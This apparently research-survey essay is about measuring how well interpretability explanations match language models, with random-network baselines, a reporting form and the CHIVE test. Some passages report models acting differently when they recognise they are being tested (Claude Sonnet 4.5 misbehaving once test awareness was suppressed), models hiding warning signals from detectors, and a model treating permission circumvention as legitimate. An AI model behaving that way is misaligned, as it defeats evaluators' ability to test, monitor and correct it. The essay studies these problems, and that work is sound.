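The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. These results arose by chance, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

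Interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment, researchers gave BERT, an early transformer language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

To catch such results, they propose running the whole method again on randomized copies of the network. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ randomized copies, the p-value is

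$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

A small value means random networks rarely score as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a test this small can reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not score significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies at any layer. Another test used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's initial token vectors alone gave an R squared of about 0.45, and passing them through randomized layers lowered it only to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the randomized ones, though the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. Most of the explained share therefore came from information already in the initial token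 vectors.

This test suits probes better than approximations of a whole model. If a sum of curves explained 99 percent of the variance of both a trained network and its randomized copies, it would still describe the trained network accurately, but the figure wouldn't be evidence of anything training had produced.

The paper calls random-network tests a low bar and also proposes a general definition. A researcher chooses a set of questions $q$ about the network, a class of allowed explanations, and an error measure $D$. The error of an explanation $e$ is its average over the questions:

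$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

If each question is about the model's output on one input and $D$ is the squared difference, then the FVU is $L(e)$ divided by the variance of the outputs. Other questions can be about the effect of changing a component. When several explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper calls for reporting all of them.

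### A reporting form

The last column of the ten-line form below shows which lines the paper's recommended workflow already includes. The lines marked "added" are drawn from problems encountered in other studies.

| Line | Why a reader needs it | In the workflow? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity explained | A match on outputs doesn't guarantee a match on loss or internal values | Yes |
| Inputs | The same predictions can score differently on different inputs | Yes |
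| Formula | Pooled and per-token scores can differ several-fold | Yes |
| Baseline | A worse baseline raises every score | Partly: it asks for a comparison such as a random network, but not for the score's zero point |
| Size of the explanation | Larger explanations generally score higher | Added |
| Total share | It decides whether the explanation can stand in for the model | Yes, as the remaining error |
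| Worst slices of the data | An average can hide failures on rare inputs | Added |
| Structure of the residual | One direction with a large variance can hide errors everywhere else | Added |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two scores may be noise | Yes |
| Agreement among equally good alternatives | A high score doesn't make an explanation unique | Yes |

The reported quantity has to fit the claim it supports. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also follows the same steps. They call the second kind explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's. By this standard, a researcher who claims to have found the model's algorithm should report the explained share of the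 intermediate values as well as of the output. The definition doesn't set a threshold for how close the match has to be.

The score is uncertain for at least two reasons. It would change if the researchers tested on other inputs or trained the approximation again. They can estimate the effect of the inputs by resampling the test data. For text, they should resample whole passages, because neighboring tokens are related. Estimating the effect of retraining requires new training runs. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* is a good example of how to report the effect of the inputs. Its plots show the range that covers the middle 80 percent of the ten prompt versions.

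Someone should choose the slices before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to leave out the slice on which the approximation does badly.

### The form filled in for a sparse autoencoder

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 fill most of the form:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity explained | Activations at a middle layer of GPT-2 |
| Inputs | Wikipedia text |
| Formula | Pooled FVU |
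| Baseline | Mean activation; random network: **blank** |
| Size of the explanation | 64 active features per token, from a dictionary about four times as large as the number of dimensions |
| Total share | 99.56% of the variance; splicing raises the loss by 0.081 nats |
| Worst slices of the data | 90.6% on tokens without unusually large activations; by type of text: **blank** |
| Structure of the residual | Almost none of the error lies along PC1; 14.1% of the variance outside PC1 is unexplained |
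| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across five training runs, for the score outside PC1; across texts: **blank** |
| Agreement among equally good alternatives | 46.6% of all features recur in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important |

Readers would judge this SAE very differently depending on whether they saw the total or the last line. The "worst slice" contains nearly all tokens. A paper with room for only two numbers would do better to print the 14.1 percent and the 5.5 percent than the 99.56 percent.

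### The form filled in for an additive approximation

Cheon and colleagues describe in detail one of their fitted models, which predicts the prices of 21,613 houses sold around Seattle in 2014 and 2015 from 21 inputs, such as floor area, year built and zip code.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity explained | The price that the fitted model predicts |
| Inputs | A held-out tenth of the sales |
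| Formula | R squared of the main and pair effects, computed by averaging as if the inputs were independent |
| Baseline | Mean prediction; randomized data: **blank** |
| Size of the explanation | Up to 21 curves and 210 surfaces |
| Total share | 99.4% |
| Worst slices of the data | **Blank** |
| Structure of the residual | Effects of three or more inputs; dropping them raises the typical error against real prices from $100,200 to $104,100 |
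| Uncertainty | **Blank** |
| Agreement among equally good alternatives | **Blank** |

The missing 0.6 percent is larger than it looks. If the dropped effects are uncorrelated with the full model's errors, their typical size in thousands of dollars is

$$\sqrt{104.1^2 - 100.2^2} \approx 28.2.$$

Leaving them out therefore changes a typical prediction by about $28,000. Variance shares are ratios of squares, so an FVU of 0.006 corresponds to a typical residual of about 8 percent of the predictions' standard deviation. Reporting the residual in dollars as well as percent would prevent most misreadings.

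The average also doesn't show which houses account for the residual. If it were concentrated in a few unusual properties, the curves would be useless to the owners of those properties, though excellent for everyone else.

The last blank matters because an equally accurate alternative exists. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, had a typical error of $100,600 on the same houses. Main and pair effects computed from the LightGBM model might or might not resemble those of Cheon and colleagues.

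Their treatment of location shows one way to avoid an arbitrary split. Latitude, longitude and zip code all describe where a house is, so the data provide little basis for dividing the credit among them. The researchers added up every main and pair effect that involves these inputs instead of interpreting three separate curves. The combined effect runs from −$248,000 to +$522,000 between the 1st and 99th percentiles of houses.

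### Presenting an explanation that isn't unique

When reasonable ways of dividing the explained share disagree, researchers can choose one convention and name it. For example, if $f = a + b$ and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, either input accounts for 90 percent of the variance if we learn it first and 10 percent if we learn it second. Researchers could write, "Each input accounts for 50 percent, with the overlap divided equally." This gives one number per input, and the numbers add up to the total. However, the 50 percent comes partly from the convention, which readers will probably leave out when they quote the number. Results from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

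Reporting the range of explained shares across conventions shows how much the share depends on the convention. Cheon and colleagues also fitted a model of airfoil noise, and its main and pair effects explain 84 percent of its variance. Cutting off the higher-order effects is only one way to get an approximation from curves and surfaces, so this figure alone doesn't show that curves and surfaces reproduce the model poorly. The paper's comparison model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), also consists entirely of curves and surfaces.

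| Model of airfoil noise | Typical error on test data |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1.10 dB |
| EBM, fitted to the data with main and pair effects | 1.55 dB |
| Full model cut down to its main and pair effects | 3.41 dB |

We can use these errors to estimate how well the EBM approximates the full model. The cut-down model must differ from the full one by at least 3.41 − 1.10 = 2.31 dB. Its FVU is 0.16, so this difference is 0.4 times the standard deviation of the full model's predictions. That standard deviation is therefore at least 2.31/0.4, or 5.78 dB. The EBM differs from the full model by at most $\sqrt{1.10^2 + 1.55^2}$, or 1.90 dB, unless the two models' errors are negatively correlated, which is unlikely because both include the same measurement noise. The EBM's FVU is then at most $(1.90/5.78)^2$, or 0.11.

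A fair report would say that main and pair effects explain 84 percent if we cut the model down to them and at least 89 percent if we fit them separately. A range covers only the conventions that someone thought to include, and it can be too wide to be useful, as with "between 10 and 90 percent" for each input of $a + b$.

The most cautious approach is to claim only what all the good alternatives share. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with a backup component. $A$ and $B$ each copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied, and because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. All three circuits support the statement that either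 component is enough to produce the output.

That statement is safe, but it doesn't describe what the network does when both components work. With more alternatives, they may all share almost nothing. Mahale's criterion requires agreement among only a stated share of the analyses rather than all of them.

More experiments can sometimes break the tie. If we force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit $\{B\}$ leaves out $A$ and predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, which leaves only $\{A, B\}$. According to the paper, if some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do. But in a large network, we don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

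A named convention seems good enough for comparing many models with the same tool. When someone will act on a statement, such as a claim that a lending model ignores age, it is better to report only what the alternatives agree on, even though this is vaguer, because they might disagree about whether the model uses age.

### Whether the share should be the target

Even a complete form shows only how well an approximation matches a model, not whether the approximation is useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, argues that usefulness should be the test. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and compared them by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. New designs lowered the error, but the team couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be.

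They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. They now want to judge even attempts at complete reverse-engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model never misbehaved in the existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The researchers understood very little of the rest of the model. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder.

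Peng and colleagues try to reconcile such disappointments with the successes of SAEs. They argue that SAEs are weak when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. They cite a comparison across 113 tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on activations. They suggest this is because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. In their view, SAEs are much better at finding concepts nobody specified, such as what makes people click on a headline.

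How much the explained share matters depends on the claim. A feature that predicts clicks can be useful even if the SAE explains little else, and researchers can check it on new headlines. A claim that a model has no feature for deception requires a share very close to 100 percent, because the feature could be in the residual, and even that share may not rule out a rare behavior.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers who developed the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal. It compares testing a model's behavior to finding a software bug with print statements, which reveal a few facts at a time, and compares understanding the model's mechanism to using a proper debugger. It also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a future model.

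On measurement, the essay replies that the field has good metrics and is far from exhausting them. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests its author can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. The essay proposes giving researchers more credit for passing stricter tests, even if the results look no more impressive than before. One such test uses activations simulated from written explanations, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. A perfect score would have a clear meaning, but the essay doesn't answer Google DeepMind's question of what an intermediate score is worth.

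In the discussion below the essay, a critic doubted that full understanding is possible. The critic argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the goal is only more robust answers, the critic saw little difference from the pragmatic approach. A supporter replied that pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal and then optimize against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. The supporter added that understanding the cause might let developers fix the problem itself.

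*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes that the field has had few practical results. For example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. Partial findings were enough in both examples, which if anything favors judging research by its uses.

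Google DeepMind acknowledges that judging by task performance also has risks. A lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and miss any careful deception.

### The CHIVE test

A good explanation of a behavior should help someone predict what would change it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind of usefulness in a program at Anthropic. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviors in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts. An AI agent then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

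In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function called with the values 10 and 2 as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

Each edit gives a claim with a known answer: either it changed the behavior substantially or it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target model's activations:

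- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- an SAE, with short descriptions of the 15 strongest features at each chosen token

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, access to a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The tools also didn't help with a second target model or when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

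The tool outputs influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but they rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

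A higher explained share might not have fixed this. Even a perfect reconstruction of an activation doesn't include what the later layers do with it, or what the activation would have been after the edit. Karvonen and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. Another is that the information is present but current tools fail to extract it.

The paper also questions how much such tools help people think of new explanations. The researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a strange behavior. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior and asked for five guesses. For every model and behavior, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. However, this is a small number of cases, and none used an SAE. The uses that Peng and colleagues recommend also involve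 searching for patterns across many texts, which CHIVE didn't test.

The test has other limits. Most of the behaviors were simple, and anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need a tool to predict the result. The researchers also barred the predictor from changing activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide an unusual behavior, where the tools could reveal concepts that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

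Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In one card, Anthropic reported that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have gotten around them had it considered this illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and reading activations doesn't establish it. They suggest treating such claims as suggestive and stating separately what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. That comparison would also belong on the form's baseline line, next to the mean and the random network.
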